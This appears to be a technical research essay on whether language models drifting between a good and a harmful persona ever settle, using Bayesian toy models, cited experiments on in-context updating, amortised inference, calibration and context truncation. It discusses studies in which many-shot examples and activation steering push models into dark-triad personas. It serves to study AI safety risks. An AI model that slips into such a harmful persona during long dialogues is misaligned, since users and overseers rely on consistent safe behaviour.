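Constant rates are a simplification. In the A/B example, b is zero because a single B permanently rules out the good persona. If the good persona sometimes slips, a return is possible, but each further harmful line makes it less likely. The summed-risk test then applies to returns as well. If the chances of returning during a harmful spell have a finite sum, some spells never end. A rollout that keeps entering such spells will eventually enter one that never ends, so Nardo's conclusion still holds.

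Because the context window is finite, neither persona can be strictly permanent, at least if every token always keeps some probability. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats each possible content of the window as a state and proves that the long-run frequencies of these states do not depend on the prompt. It credits Nardo's post with a similar idea. For simpler models that predict from the last few tokens, *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) states the standard result that the frequencies along a single endless text converge to these long-run values if every context can eventually lead to every other and the chain has no fixed cycle. For a and b, a/(a+b) is therefore also the share of time that one long rollout spends in the harmful persona.

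This is also a claim about the limit. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny network with two symbols and a three-token window. With ordinary sampling, it settled into its long-run frequencies after 300 steps. When they made sampling strongly favour the most likely token, it had still not settled after a million. A large model has far more states, so a harmful persona could last longer than any real run without being permanent. Nardo weakened her claim to say that such states are approximately absorbing.

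Reversals do occur: in adversarial chats where a model recovered, *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) found that misaligned episodes lasted about two turns on average.

The share of time spent in the harmful persona is a reasonable measure of the damage from an assistant that is occasionally rude. But if an agent can delete files or send money, one brief switch may be enough to do the damage, so the probability of a first switch matters more. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) takes this second approach, modeling agent runs as chains that end in success or failure and analyzing how long they take to end.

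Wang and colleagues use made-up rates to illustrate how a run can become contaminated and then fail. At each step, a clean run has a 0.03 probability of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 0.05 probability of failing irreversibly. Without recovery, about 10% of runs last 100 steps without failing. If a contaminated run also has a 0.25 probability per step of becoming clean again, about 60% do. Every run still eventually fails, but recovery cuts the long-run risk of failure from 3% per step to about 0.5%.

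## Fast approximate inference and its errors on unusual long dialogues

Working out every persona's likelihood at every token would take an enormous amount of computation. A transformer uses much less computation by passing the context through a fixed number of layers to produce a prediction, without having to list the personas or multiply any likelihoods.

Any resemblance to Bayes' rule has to come from training. The training loss at each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. For text drawn from a known mixture of sources, Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, split the average loss into two parts:

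$$E\big[-\log Q(\text{next}\mid\text{context})\big]=E\big[-\log Q_B(\text{next}\mid\text{context})\big]+E\big[D(Q_B\,\|\,Q)\big]$$

Q is the network and Q_B is the ideal predictor. The first term on the right is the ideal predictor's loss, which training cannot remove. The second is the KL divergence between the two predictions, averaged over the training contexts. Lowering the loss therefore moves the network towards Bayes' rule. But each kind of context affects the average only in proportion to how often it occurs in training.

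Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the network learns to infer once, during training, and the computation this takes is spread over every later problem. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) describes in-context learning this way and uses the term "Bayes gap" for the network's extra loss compared with the ideal predictor.

### The amortisation gap

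The idea comes from variational inference, a method for approximating posteriors that take too much computation to calculate exactly. A statistician picks a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and searches for the member closest to the true posterior. Repeating this search for every data point is slow. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and regenerate it, instead uses an encoder trained to output an approximate posterior in one pass.

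Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, divided the resulting error into two parts. If p is the true posterior, q* the best member of the family and q the encoder's answer, then

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\underbrace{D(q^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{D(q\,\|\,p)-D(q^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{amortisation gap}}$$

The approximation gap comes from using too simple a family of distributions, and the amortisation gap from using a single network for all data points instead of searching separately for each. To measure the amortisation gap, Cremer and colleagues trained autoencoders on three collections of images, then ran the slow search on up to 1,000 images from each. The table gives the average gaps per image in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

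| Images | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Small photographs (3-bit CIFAR) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

On the photographs, the shortcut caused much more error than the simple family, even though the encoder had trained on these same images. A larger encoder reduced the amortisation gap to 1.11 nats for the digits and 3.09 for the clothing. *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) credits Cremer and colleagues with the first discussion of this gap and studies it in models of sequences. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that too little encoder capacity widens the gap, but too much makes the encoder overfit its training data and do worse on new data.

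We can infer little from these numbers about the size of the error in a language model, which has no explicit family of approximate posteriors. But the cause is the same, because a language model uses one set of weights for every inference problem, and for some problems the result will be less accurate than a separate calculation would give.

### Tests against an exact posterior

Researchers can measure the error directly if they choose the prior and generate the training data from it. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, did this with Gaussian processes, which are priors over curves. Given noisy observations of a curve, a short formula gives the exact prediction at any new point. They trained transformers with 2 to 32 layers on artificial datasets and compared the networks' predictions with the formula's.

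They also proved that attention layers can carry out a standard iterative method for this problem, one step per layer, so more layers give a more accurate answer. In the experiments, the error fell with depth. At a fixed depth, it grew with the number of observations, because a larger dataset takes more steps to solve. In their construction, the number of layers needed to keep the error constant is roughly proportional to the number of observations. They don't claim that practical networks follow this rule, and the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. On a dataset of house prices in Sacramento, a trained network matched the Gaussian process closely except in areas with no nearby houses to learn from.

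Feder and Urbanke's experiments are closer to text. They trained transformers on sequences of symbols, with new hidden parameters drawn for each sequence, and compared the models' predictions with the ideal ones. Their simplest source is a coin that produces a 1 with probability either 0.2 or 0.8, each equally likely at the start, which makes it almost the same as the two-persona example. A two-layer network with about 117,000 parameters learned to predict it almost as well as the ideal predictor, with a total divergence of about 0.0024 bits over 256 predictions.

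A total this small limits how much the rollouts can differ. If K is the total divergence in nats, Pinsker's inequality gives, for any event,

$$\big|\,Q(\text{event})-Q_B(\text{event})\,\big|\le\sqrt{K/2}$$

For the coin, the difference in an event's probability is at most about 3 percentage points. This bound applies to events such as a switch at any point in the 256 predictions, and it covers text that the network generates itself. On a problem this simple, imperfect inference could therefore make very little difference to how often rollouts switch.

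A harder source used 16 symbols, each standing for a pair of hidden values. The table that matched symbols to pairs changed with every sequence, so the ideal predictor had to average over about 259 million possible tables. A two-layer network's loss after 1,024 symbols was 0.105 bits per symbol above the ideal, and four times as much training reduced this only to 0.091 bits. With that longer training, an eight-layer network came within 0.002 bits of the ideal, which suggests that the two-layer network was too small.

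Even the eight-layer networks accumulated about 9 bits of excess loss over the whole sequence. Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit on the error in their probabilities when the total is that large, so their estimate of the chance of a switch could be nearly right or badly wrong.

The eight-layer networks did worst in the middle of the sequence, with an excess loss of 0.022 to 0.025 bits after 256 symbols. Feder and Urbanke suggest that this is because the ideal prediction at that stage still depends on many plausible tables. Earlier it depends mostly on the prior, and later the evidence has shown which table is right. They also suggest that networks learn rare patterns last. On another source, whose rare patterns appear in long contexts, doubling the training still improved predictions after 1,024 symbols. They say their results are consistent with both explanations but don't establish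 either.

These results support a strong reply to worries about approximate inference. Given enough layers and training, transformers often follow the exact posterior closely on the kinds of sequence they trained on. They can do so even when the hidden variable is the type of source. In one experiment, the network had to infer which of three families a sequence came from, much as a language model must infer which persona is writing. After four symbols, a four-layer network's loss was only 0.003 to 0.005 bits above that of the ideal predictor.

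Two other experiments show how far this reply extends. In the first, Feder and Urbanke shuffled the symbols so that the test sequences no longer fitted the family the network had trained on. After 1,024 symbols, the network's loss was still 2.31 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor given the true source. The gap was 2.30 bits for a Bayesian predictor with the same mistaken assumptions, so the network was following Bayes' rule closely and still predicting badly. In the second, the source changed after 256 symbols, though the network had trained only on sources that stay the same. The change was still adding about 0.35 bits per symbol to the network's loss 768 symbols later, much as it would for a Bayesian predictor that assumes a fixed source. A dialogue unlike anything in training, or a persona that changes partway through, could cause similar errors.

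A model can also do one part of inference well and another poorly. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on several interleaved number sequences, each marked with its own label. The networks learned fairly early to continue a resumed sequence after seeing its first new entry. They learned much later to predict that first entry from the label alone, although the context contained everything needed for both tasks. A language model might similarly continue a returning character well but be slow to recognise the character from a name alone.

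The networks in Feder and Urbanke's study were tiny compared with a modern language model, with at most 26 million parameters and 64 symbols. The study's main measure, average loss, is also not very sensitive to switching risk. After ten A's in the A/B example, the ideal probability of a B is about 0.0005. A model that put it at 0.005 would have ten times the switching risk, but its loss would be only 0.005 bits higher per output. That is less than the 0.01 bits per symbol that Feder and Urbanke use to describe how close their largest models came to the ideal.

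### Why rare dialogues stay badly learned

Suppose one training token in a million comes from unusual long dialogues, and the network's loss on those tokens is 1 nat higher than the ideal predictor's. That is a large error. It means that the network typically gives the actual next token about 37% of the probability that it should. Correcting the error completely would reduce the average loss by

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\times 1\ \text{nat}=0.000001\ \text{nats}$$

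Correcting an error of 0.001 nats on 1% of all tokens would reduce the average loss by ten times as much. A network with limited capacity and training will tend to fix the small, common error first.

A model with a low average excess loss can still make large errors in rare cases. If the average excess loss is ε, the excess loss on a fraction f of the tokens can be as high as ε/f. An average of 0.01 bits per token is compatible with an error of 1 bit per token on 1% of the text, and it puts no practical limit on the error for one token in a million.

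On the other hand, one token in a million is still ten million tokens in a training set of ten trillion. Unusual dialogues also share their grammar, topics and many of their characters with ordinary ones, so much of what a network learns from common text should carry over. The calculation shows that training puts little pressure on the network to correct errors specific to rare dialogues, but it doesn't show that those errors are large. The errors most likely to remain involve things the network can seldom learn from common text, such as how much weight to give the three-hundredth polite reply from a suspicious character.

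Developers can also include more examples of rare contexts in training. Kang, Lee and Cheng found that training on a wider range of dataset sizes improved predictions on large datasets, including some larger than any in training. Post-training on long conversations might similarly help a language model, at least for the kinds of conversation included.

### Errors that cancel and errors that accumulate

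Whether a small error matters in a long dialogue depends on how it combines with the errors on other turns. Let dᵢ be the evidence that turn i should add to the log odds for the good persona, and let eᵢ be the model's error on that turn. Starting from log odds of ℓ₀, the model's log odds after n turns are

$$\hat{\ell}_n=\ell_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i+\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i$$

If the errors are independent and average zero, they partly cancel. Their total typically grows with the square root of the number of turns, while steady evidence grows in proportion to the number of turns, so the evidence eventually outweighs the errors. But if the errors have a consistent direction, their total also grows in proportion to the number of turns, and a longer dialogue doesn't help the evidence outweigh them.

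The subtle harmful persona from earlier misbehaves once in a hundred replies, so each good reply is worth about 0.01 nats of evidence for a good persona that never misbehaves. The table assumes the two personas start out equally likely and compares two kinds of error the model could make on each reply. One always favours the harmful persona by 0.02 nats, and the other is random with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats.

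| Good replies so far | Ideal log odds | With systematic error | With random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 ± 0.06 |
| 100 | +1 | −1 | +1 ± 0.2 |
| 500 | +5 | −5 | +5 ± 0.45 |

After 500 good replies, the ideal predictor gives the harmful persona a probability of 0.7%. The model with the systematic error gives it 99.3%, because it treats each good reply as slight evidence for the harmful persona rather than against it.

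The systematic error also has a large effect on rollouts. The ideal predictor's risk of switching falls from 1 in 200 per reply at the start to about 1 in 15,000 after 500 good replies, while the model's rises to about 1 in 100. About half of the ideal predictor's rollouts would switch within 500 replies, compared with about 99% of the model's. Yet when the good persona is writing, the model's extra loss is at most about 0.01 nats per reply, or 0.0001 nats per token for 100-token replies. Because this loss is so small and such dialogues are rare, training would put almost no pressure on the network to correct the error.

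The direction and size of the error both matter. An error of 0.005 nats towards the harmful persona would only halve the rate at which the model becomes confident in the good persona, giving log odds of +2.5 after 500 replies. An error towards the good persona would make the model confident too quickly.

Random error is harmless only when it is small enough relative to the evidence. The typical total error equals the total evidence after (s/d)² replies, where s is the standard deviation of the error per reply and d is the evidence per reply. In the table, this happens after four replies. If s were 0.5 nats instead, it would take 2,500 replies, and after 500 the model would still favour the harmful persona about a third of the time.

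Errors within a single dialogue are probably not independent, because the same weights process every turn. A network that misjudges one polite reply from a character will probably misjudge the next in much the same way. The errors could average zero across dialogues, favouring the good persona in some and the harmful one in others, and still accumulate within each dialogue. Suppose each dialogue has its own constant error per reply, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 nats. In about 16% of dialogues, the error would outweigh the 0.01 nats of evidence from each reply, and the model would grow steadily more confident in the wrong persona. Measuring only the average error across dialogues would not reveal this.

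But a model that adds up one error per turn may be too pessimistic. Attention lets a transformer consult the earlier text again at every token, so it doesn't have to carry forward a running total. Feder and Urbanke suggest that attention can count past events exactly, so the network only has to learn how to turn the counts into a prediction. If the error in that last step stays within a fixed range, enough evidence will eventually outweigh it.

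The results with the changing tables fit this more optimistic picture. The eight-layer networks' excess loss fell by about 90% between 256 and 1,024 symbols. A systematic error large enough to outweigh the evidence would have made it grow. But by that point the ideal predictor had almost identified the table. A persona that misbehaves once in a hundred replies takes much longer to identify, and each reply provides so little evidence that even a small consistent error could outweigh it.

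## How quickly real language models update on evidence about a persona

Under Bayes' rule, a hundred equally informative replies move the log odds a hundred times as far as one reply. Real language models typically update less than that, because each additional reply shifts them less than the one before.

### The belief-dynamics model

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a formula to this slowdown. They filled a model's context with N chat exchanges. In each one the user asks whether the assistant would say a given statement, and the assistant answers yes or no as a particular persona would. They then asked about a new statement and recorded the probability of the answer that fitted the persona. Their formula for the persona's log odds after N examples is

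$$\text{log odds}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here b is the starting log odds, γ sets how much evidence the examples carry, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose their value. If α is 0, the evidence grows in proportion to N, as exact updating requires when every example is equally informative. If α is 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples, and the hundredth example adds about a twentieth as much as the first. With α at 0.5 and γ at 1, a persona that starts at log odds of −4 needs 16 examples to become as probable as its alternative, and one that starts at −8 needs 64. Under exact updating, the second persona would need only twice as many examples as the first.

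Three of the five personas were the "dark triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. Of the other two, one subscribes to moral nihilism and one believes that life has no meaning. Post-training suppresses all five, so they start with low odds. Bigelow and colleagues ran the main experiments on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and repeated them on the similarly sized Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They tried 25 values of N from 0 to 128 and averaged over 100 random sequences of examples for each value.

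They also varied activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal state to push its output towards or away from a persona. Within a moderate range, steering shifted the log odds by a constant amount, much as changing the prior would. The full model therefore includes a term for steering strength, and it has four fitted numbers for each pair of language model and persona. Its predictions for held-out data correlated with the measured probabilities at r = 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The correlation was also 0.98 on Llama-3.1-70B, although that language model adopted the personas after only a few examples.

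That fit is impressive, but the held-out data differed from the fitting data only in steering strength and covered the same range of N. The fit shows that the formula interpolates well between steering strengths, but doesn't show whether it holds for the thousandth example. The correlation is also insensitive to differences between small probabilities. If the alternative persona keeps 1% of the probability after 128 examples instead of 0.01%, r is almost unchanged, but the switching risk is a hundred times higher.

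Applying the curve to good behaviour is an extrapolation. In the experiments, researchers wrote examples that led models to take on unwanted personas that were improbable at first. The convergence argument concerns a good persona that starts out probable and gains support from the model's own replies. The closest data come from a supplementary test on traits with higher priors, such as an interest in science or music. The formula fitted these traits less well (r = 0.87), and in some cases the probability rose more sharply or levelled off earlier than for the unwanted personas.

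The experiments also contain only examples that agree with each other, so α could describe either of two behaviors. A model might discount all evidence that arrives late in a context, in which case one abusive line after 500 polite ones would count for little. Or it might discount only repeated evidence, which would be much worse for the good persona because the abusive line would count in full and most of the polite lines would not.

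### What slow updating does to rollouts

Suppose a predictor in the A/B example gives every piece of evidence half its proper weight, which means raising each likelihood to the power 0.5. Statisticians call the result of using a power below one a fractional posterior. After n A's, the predictor's odds for the good persona are 2^(n/2) to 1 instead of 2ⁿ to 1. But a single B still rules out the good persona, because that persona gives B a probability of zero, and zero raised to any positive power is zero.

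| Log odds for the good persona after n A's (base 2) | Rollouts that never switch |
|---|---|
| n (exact updating) | 50% |
| n/2 (fractional posterior) | 29% |
| √n (the belief-dynamics form with α = 0.5) | 14% |

All three predictors start with the same prior, and their probability for the good persona approaches 1 if the A's continue. With the slower ones, the risk of bad behavior lasts longer than the evidence justifies.

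Slow updating also breaks the rule that the harmful persona's average probability stays the same from step to step. The first output is A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. Under the fractional posterior, A lowers the harmful persona's probability from 0.50 to 0.414 and B raises it to 1, so the average rises to 0.56. If the good persona outputs B once in a thousand replies, so that B is no longer conclusive, the average still rises to 0.55. Discounting all evidence evenly therefore favours the harmful persona in this example, because the evidence for the good persona comes in many weak pieces and the evidence for the harmful one in a single strong piece.

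If the residual risk falls as exp(−γN^(1−α)), more rollouts switch, but the summed-risk test implies that some never do, because the sum of the risk over all steps is finite for any positive γ and any α below 1. If the log odds grow only with the logarithm of N, the risk falls as N^(−c). When c is 1 or less, the sum is infinite, so by the same test every rollout eventually switches.

The table gives the harmful persona's probability after N good replies on two curves with the same starting point. The log odds for the good persona, in nats, are 1 + 0.25√N on the first curve and 1 + ln(1 + N/8) on the second. Data from 128 examples may not distinguish the two curves.

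| Good replies so far | Square-root growth | Logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 18.2% | 19.7% |
| 16 | 11.9% | 10.9% |
| 64 | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| 128 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.014% | 0.29% |
| 10,000 | about 5 in a trillion | 0.029% |

The curves differ by at most 2.5 percentage points over the first 128 replies. If the harmful persona misbehaves once in a hundred replies, then with square-root growth, 97% of the rollouts that haven't switched by 128 replies never switch. With logarithmic growth, all of these rollouts eventually switch, although 88% are still good after 10,000 replies and 77% after a million.

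Bigelow and colleagues' derivation starts from an assumption that can make the total risk of wrong answers infinite, but ends with a formula that makes it finite. It assumes that a model's loss on the nth example approaches its limit as a power of n, with exponent α. When a wrong answer is improbable, the loss nearly equals that answer's probability, so the risks would have an infinite sum if α were below 1, and would level off at a constant if the limit were above zero. The derivation then adds up these losses to get the N^(1−α) term and puts that term into a formula for the next answer, where the risk falls much faster. The assumption and the formula can still agree well enough over the range of the data.

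### Which curve the data favour

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared four formulas. Its Bayesian law describes a learner that updates over a fixed set of tasks. The learner's log odds grow in proportion to the number of examples times a fitted efficiency, so an efficiency below one has the same effect as a fractional posterior. The other three formulas were a power law, a bounded power law and a logistic curve in the logarithm of the number of examples. The logistic curve corresponds to log odds that grow with that logarithm, apart from a fitted scale and offset.

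They first trained small transformers on text from five artificial sources with equal prior probabilities. When they fitted each formula to all the data, the errors relative to the average probability were nearly identical, between 0.0268 and 0.0279. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law did best, with an error of 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law, 0.081 for the logistic curve and 0.114 for the bounded power law. The priors it recovered were roughly equal, like the true ones.

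The advantage disappeared on seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The average errors were 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore say only that their results are compatible with Bayesian updating. The results leave the long-run question open, because the formulas that fit about equally well include some with a finite total risk and some whose total risk can grow without limit.

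Their comparison of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B is more informative about personas. Instruction tuning lowered the fitted prior for harmful behaviour, but enough examples still drove the posterior for that behaviour close to its maximum. Post-training apparently changed b but left the model able to update towards the harmful persona. The model might also be able to update towards the good persona, but the experiment did not test that.

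*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on a different task, reading random walks through two networks of words, one arranged as a grid and the other as a ring. It used the same N^(1−α) growth as Bigelow and colleagues' formula, but also fitted the accuracy at which each curve levels off. That formula has no such parameter, so the residual risk it predicts must fall to zero as N grows. If persona curves level off at 99.9%, the risk never falls below 1 in 1,000 per answer.

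Kowalyshyn and colleagues also asked whether the model infers a hidden structure or copies recent transitions, and concluded that it probably does both. When the two walks were mixed equally, the model's internal state represented the grid and the ring separately. Transplanting part of that state from one run to another raised the probability of moves that the second run's context had never shown, which copying alone would not explain. The distinction matters for personas because copying could keep a polite conversation polite without making the harmful persona any less probable, so a new kind of request could still bring that persona out.

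A flattening curve doesn't by itself show that a model updates inexactly. *Belief Dynamics* takes growth proportional to N as the Bayesian standard, which assumes a fixed alternative hypothesis. *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (2026), a study of language learning, works out how evidence builds up when a form never appears. If the alternative hypothesis must produce the form at some minimum rate, the evidence grows at least in proportion to the number of opportunities. If it may produce the form arbitrarily rarely, the evidence can grow logarithmically or more slowly. For example, after n A's, the predictor with a uniform prior over the rate of B's has only ln(n+1) nats of evidence for a speaker who never outputs B.

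Averaging can flatten a curve too. Suppose each example adds 0.4 nats to the log odds in half of the sequences and 0.1 in the other half, starting from even odds. The log odds rise in a straight line within every sequence, but the log odds of the averaged probability are 1.8 after 10 examples and only 4.7 after 40. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over sequences, and say their model fits these better than it fits individual contexts.

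The reason for the flattening affects how many rollouts switch. An exact updater may be slow because its prior includes very subtle harmful personas, but its rollouts still switch exactly as often as that prior implies. When a model is slow because it underweights evidence, its rollouts can switch more often than its prior implies, as in the A/B example.

### Falck's martingale tests

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests the averaging rule on models' own output. When the order of the observations carries no information, an exact Bayesian predictor can fill in the next several items by sampling, and its prediction for the item after them must, on average, match its original prediction for the next item. A model that fails this test changes its predictions, on average, after reading its own samples, which contain no new information.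 Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination".

Three experiments compared language models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several generations of GPT, with a reference Bayesian model.

- **Coin flips.** The models read 50 flips of a coin that came up 1 with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, then generated more. Over 25 generated flips most models stayed within the reference model's 95% intervals, though GPT-4 often did not. Over 100 flips, departures were more frequent.
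- **Bell-curve numbers.** The models read 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and generated 50 more. All except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.
- **Patient records.** GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read 80 short text records, each saying whether a patient had a symptom and a disease, and generated 40 more. Both failed.

The coin experiment also tested whether the models' uncertainty shrinks correctly as they read more flips. Falck and colleagues generated many continuations from the same context, estimated the coin's bias from each, and measured how widely the estimates spread. Under exact Bayesian updating, the spread falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of flips read. It fell more slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few flips. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

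Falck and colleagues plotted fractional posteriors alongside the models. Giving all evidence half its weight makes the spread about 1.4 times as wide at every sample size, but it doesn't change how fast the spread falls as the sample grows. A slower rate therefore suggests that the discount grows with the amount of evidence, as in Bigelow and colleagues' curve. The agreement is encouraging, but one result concerns coins and the other personas, and only two of the four models plotted showed the slower rate clearly.

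These are small, artificial tests on models that are now several generations old, and they may understate the problem for long rollouts. Falck and colleagues noticed that long generated sequences often went badly wrong. They expected a small chance of leaving the task at each step to add up, so they kept most sequences short and made their checks robust to outliers. That was sensible for testing typical behaviour, but it could hide switches, which are rare departures in long rollouts.

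### Two replies

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) accepts that models violate these rules, for example by giving different predictions when the same examples appear in a different order, but argues that the violations matter only as far as they worsen predictions. After 256 examples, the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B were 0.020 bits per symbol worse than the exact Bayesian ones for a two-way choice and 0.039 bits worse for a four-way choice. For the 14B model, the figures were 0.011 and 0.022. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the simple frequencies in the context, especially with few examples.

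This is a good defence of the models as predictors but a weaker one of their rollouts, because average loss is a poor guide to switching risk. The figures also cannot show whether a model's risk in a two-way choice is below 0.5%. Chlon and colleagues mixed each of the model's predictions with 1% of a uniform distribution before comparing, which kept every probability at or above that level.

The other reply concerns ordinary questions. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers included each time. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting a few independently sampled answers in the prompt reduced the drift, and so did fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones. OLMo-3-7B, another open model,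 also drifted less after these changes.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the violation is mostly temporary in this setting, but note that steady averages are necessary, not sufficient, for exact updating. For personas, a temporary drift could still have a lasting effect. For example, the harmful persona's average probability could rise from 5% to 8% over the first few replies and then stay there. A model that settles because it repeats its earlier answers would look equally stable.

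### What calibration measurements leave out

A model is well calibrated if events it gives a 90% probability happen 90% of the time. To calculate the usual summary, expected calibration error, researchers group answers by the model's confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Kim and colleagues found that this error doesn't reliably fall when a model becomes more coherent. On a test of general knowledge, adding one and then five sampled answers to the prompt lowered it from 0.176 to 0.154 and then to 0.128, but on a commonsense test, the same changes raised it from 0.127 to 0.152 and then to 0.197.

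Other measures track changes in belief. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduces the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, the correlation between how far a model's log odds move and how far its own likelihoods imply they should move. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies it both to beliefs that models state in words and to beliefs read from their internal states, and points out that it measures self-consistency. A more serious drawback for studying slow updating is that correlation ignores scale, so a model that always moves exactly half as far as it should gets a perfect score.

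*Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's earlier belief predicts the direction in which that belief next changes. If only new evidence drove the change, there would be no such relationship. A positive relationship means the model tends to entrench what it already believed. The measure can detect a consistent bias, but averaging over many questions can hide opposite biases on different questions.

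Models that update more on evidence are not necessarily more accurate. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models up to 16 short pieces of evidence about a hypothesis and tracked the change in log odds. Every model ended with more probability on the true answer than it started with, and the gain was statistically clear in 19 of 21 combinations of model and field. But the model that updated most, Qwen3 without its extended reasoning, also had the worst Brier score, which is the average squared error of its probabilities.

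Even perfect average calibration would be weak evidence that a model has the right persona odds. In the A/B example, a quarter of the speakers' outputs are B, so a predictor that ignores the context and always gives B a 25% probability is perfectly calibrated over their text. It also passes the martingale test, because its predictions never change. But only about 6% of its rollouts would have no B in their first ten outputs, compared with just over half of the ideal predictor's.

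To detect this failure, a tester would have to check calibration separately after zero, ten and a hundred good replies. Nobody can check a real model's persona odds this way, because ordinary text isn't labeled with the persona that wrote it. Testers can measure how often harmful replies occur, but they need a lot of data when such replies are rare. A calibration measure that groups all probabilities below 10% together would also barely distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000.

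## Evidence lost through context limits, summaries and diluted attention

In a long enough conversation, a model loses access to some of the evidence, whereas slow updating leaves the evidence available but gives it too little weight. A model's context window is the limited number of tokens it can read at once. When a conversation no longer fits, the surrounding software has to drop or condense the older text.

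### Dropping the oldest replies

The simplest method is truncation, which deletes the oldest text to make room for the newest. The commenter who imagined a model that sees only its last ten outputs applied this limit to the A/B example. Even when all ten outputs are A's, the most favourable case, the harmful persona still has a probability of 1/1025, and the risk of switching is 1/2050. Since the risk is at least this high with each output, the probability that the model eventually switches approaches 1 as the outputs continue.

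If the context holds 100 outputs instead of ten, the floor on the switching risk falls to about 1 in 2.5 × 10³⁰, which is negligible. But the longer context helps this much only because a persona that outputs B half the time is easy to recognise. If the harmful persona misbehaves in 1% of its replies, 100 good replies multiply its odds by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Starting from even odds, its probability is then 27%, and the switching risk is 0.27% per reply.

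| How often the harmful persona misbehaves | Replies in view | Its lowest probability | Expected wait for a switch from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 10 | 0.1% | 2,050 replies |
| Half the time | 100 | below 10⁻³⁰ | 2.5 × 10³⁰ replies |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 27% | 370 replies |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.004% | 2.3 million replies |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 27% | 3,700 replies |

For any window length, the most dangerous harmful persona misbehaves at an intermediate rate, because one that misbehaves very often is soon ruled out and one that almost never misbehaves poses little threat. If the harmful and well-behaved personas start out equally likely, the most dangerous one misbehaves about 1.3 times per window on average, and the expected wait before the model misbehaves is about 3.6 windows. An ideal predictor is also slow to rule out such a persona, but its risk of misbehaving keeps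 falling.

### What takes the place of lost evidence

When a good reply drops out of the context window, the log odds of the well-behaved persona lose what that reply added and move back towards the prior set by training. The risk from forgetting therefore depends on that prior. With a 100-reply window and a persona that misbehaves in 1% of its replies, lowering that persona's prior probability from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,000 raises the expected wait for a bad reply from 370 replies to about 270,000.

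Truncation doesn't change the average rate of harmful outputs if each persona behaves the same way throughout and the predictor applies Bayes' rule exactly to the outputs in its window. With a window of ten, the first ten outputs come from the mixture of personas. The predictor draws the eleventh from the mixture's exact probabilities given those ten, so the sequence of eleven has the same distribution as eleven outputs from the mixture. After the oldest is deleted, the remaining ten still follow the mixture's distribution, and the same argument applies at every later step.

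In the A/B example, a quarter of all outputs are therefore B's at every step, with or without truncation, but truncation changes how the B's are spread across rollouts. An ideal predictor produces no B's in half the rollouts, whereas a predictor with a ten-output window alternates in every rollout between spells of only A's and mixed spells. Once ten A's fill the window, a B takes about 2,050 outputs to appear. A's and B's are then equally likely until ten A's in a row push the last B out of the window, which takes about 2,046 outputs. If the harmful persona's prior were 1 in 1,000, the mixed spells would take up only about 0.1% of the time.

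The commenter concluded that every rollout eventually becomes permanently harmful, which is a harsher result, by assuming that a harmful persona outputs only B's after its first B. Under that assumption, no later run of A's can push the B's out of the context window. The danger of truncation therefore depends heavily on whether harmful behaviour persists. The commenter's conclusion also requires a predictor that has no information about how long the text has been running. If B's are permanent, ten A's in the window prove that no B came before them, so a predictor that tracked its position could, at output 1,000, count all 1,000 A's as evidence.

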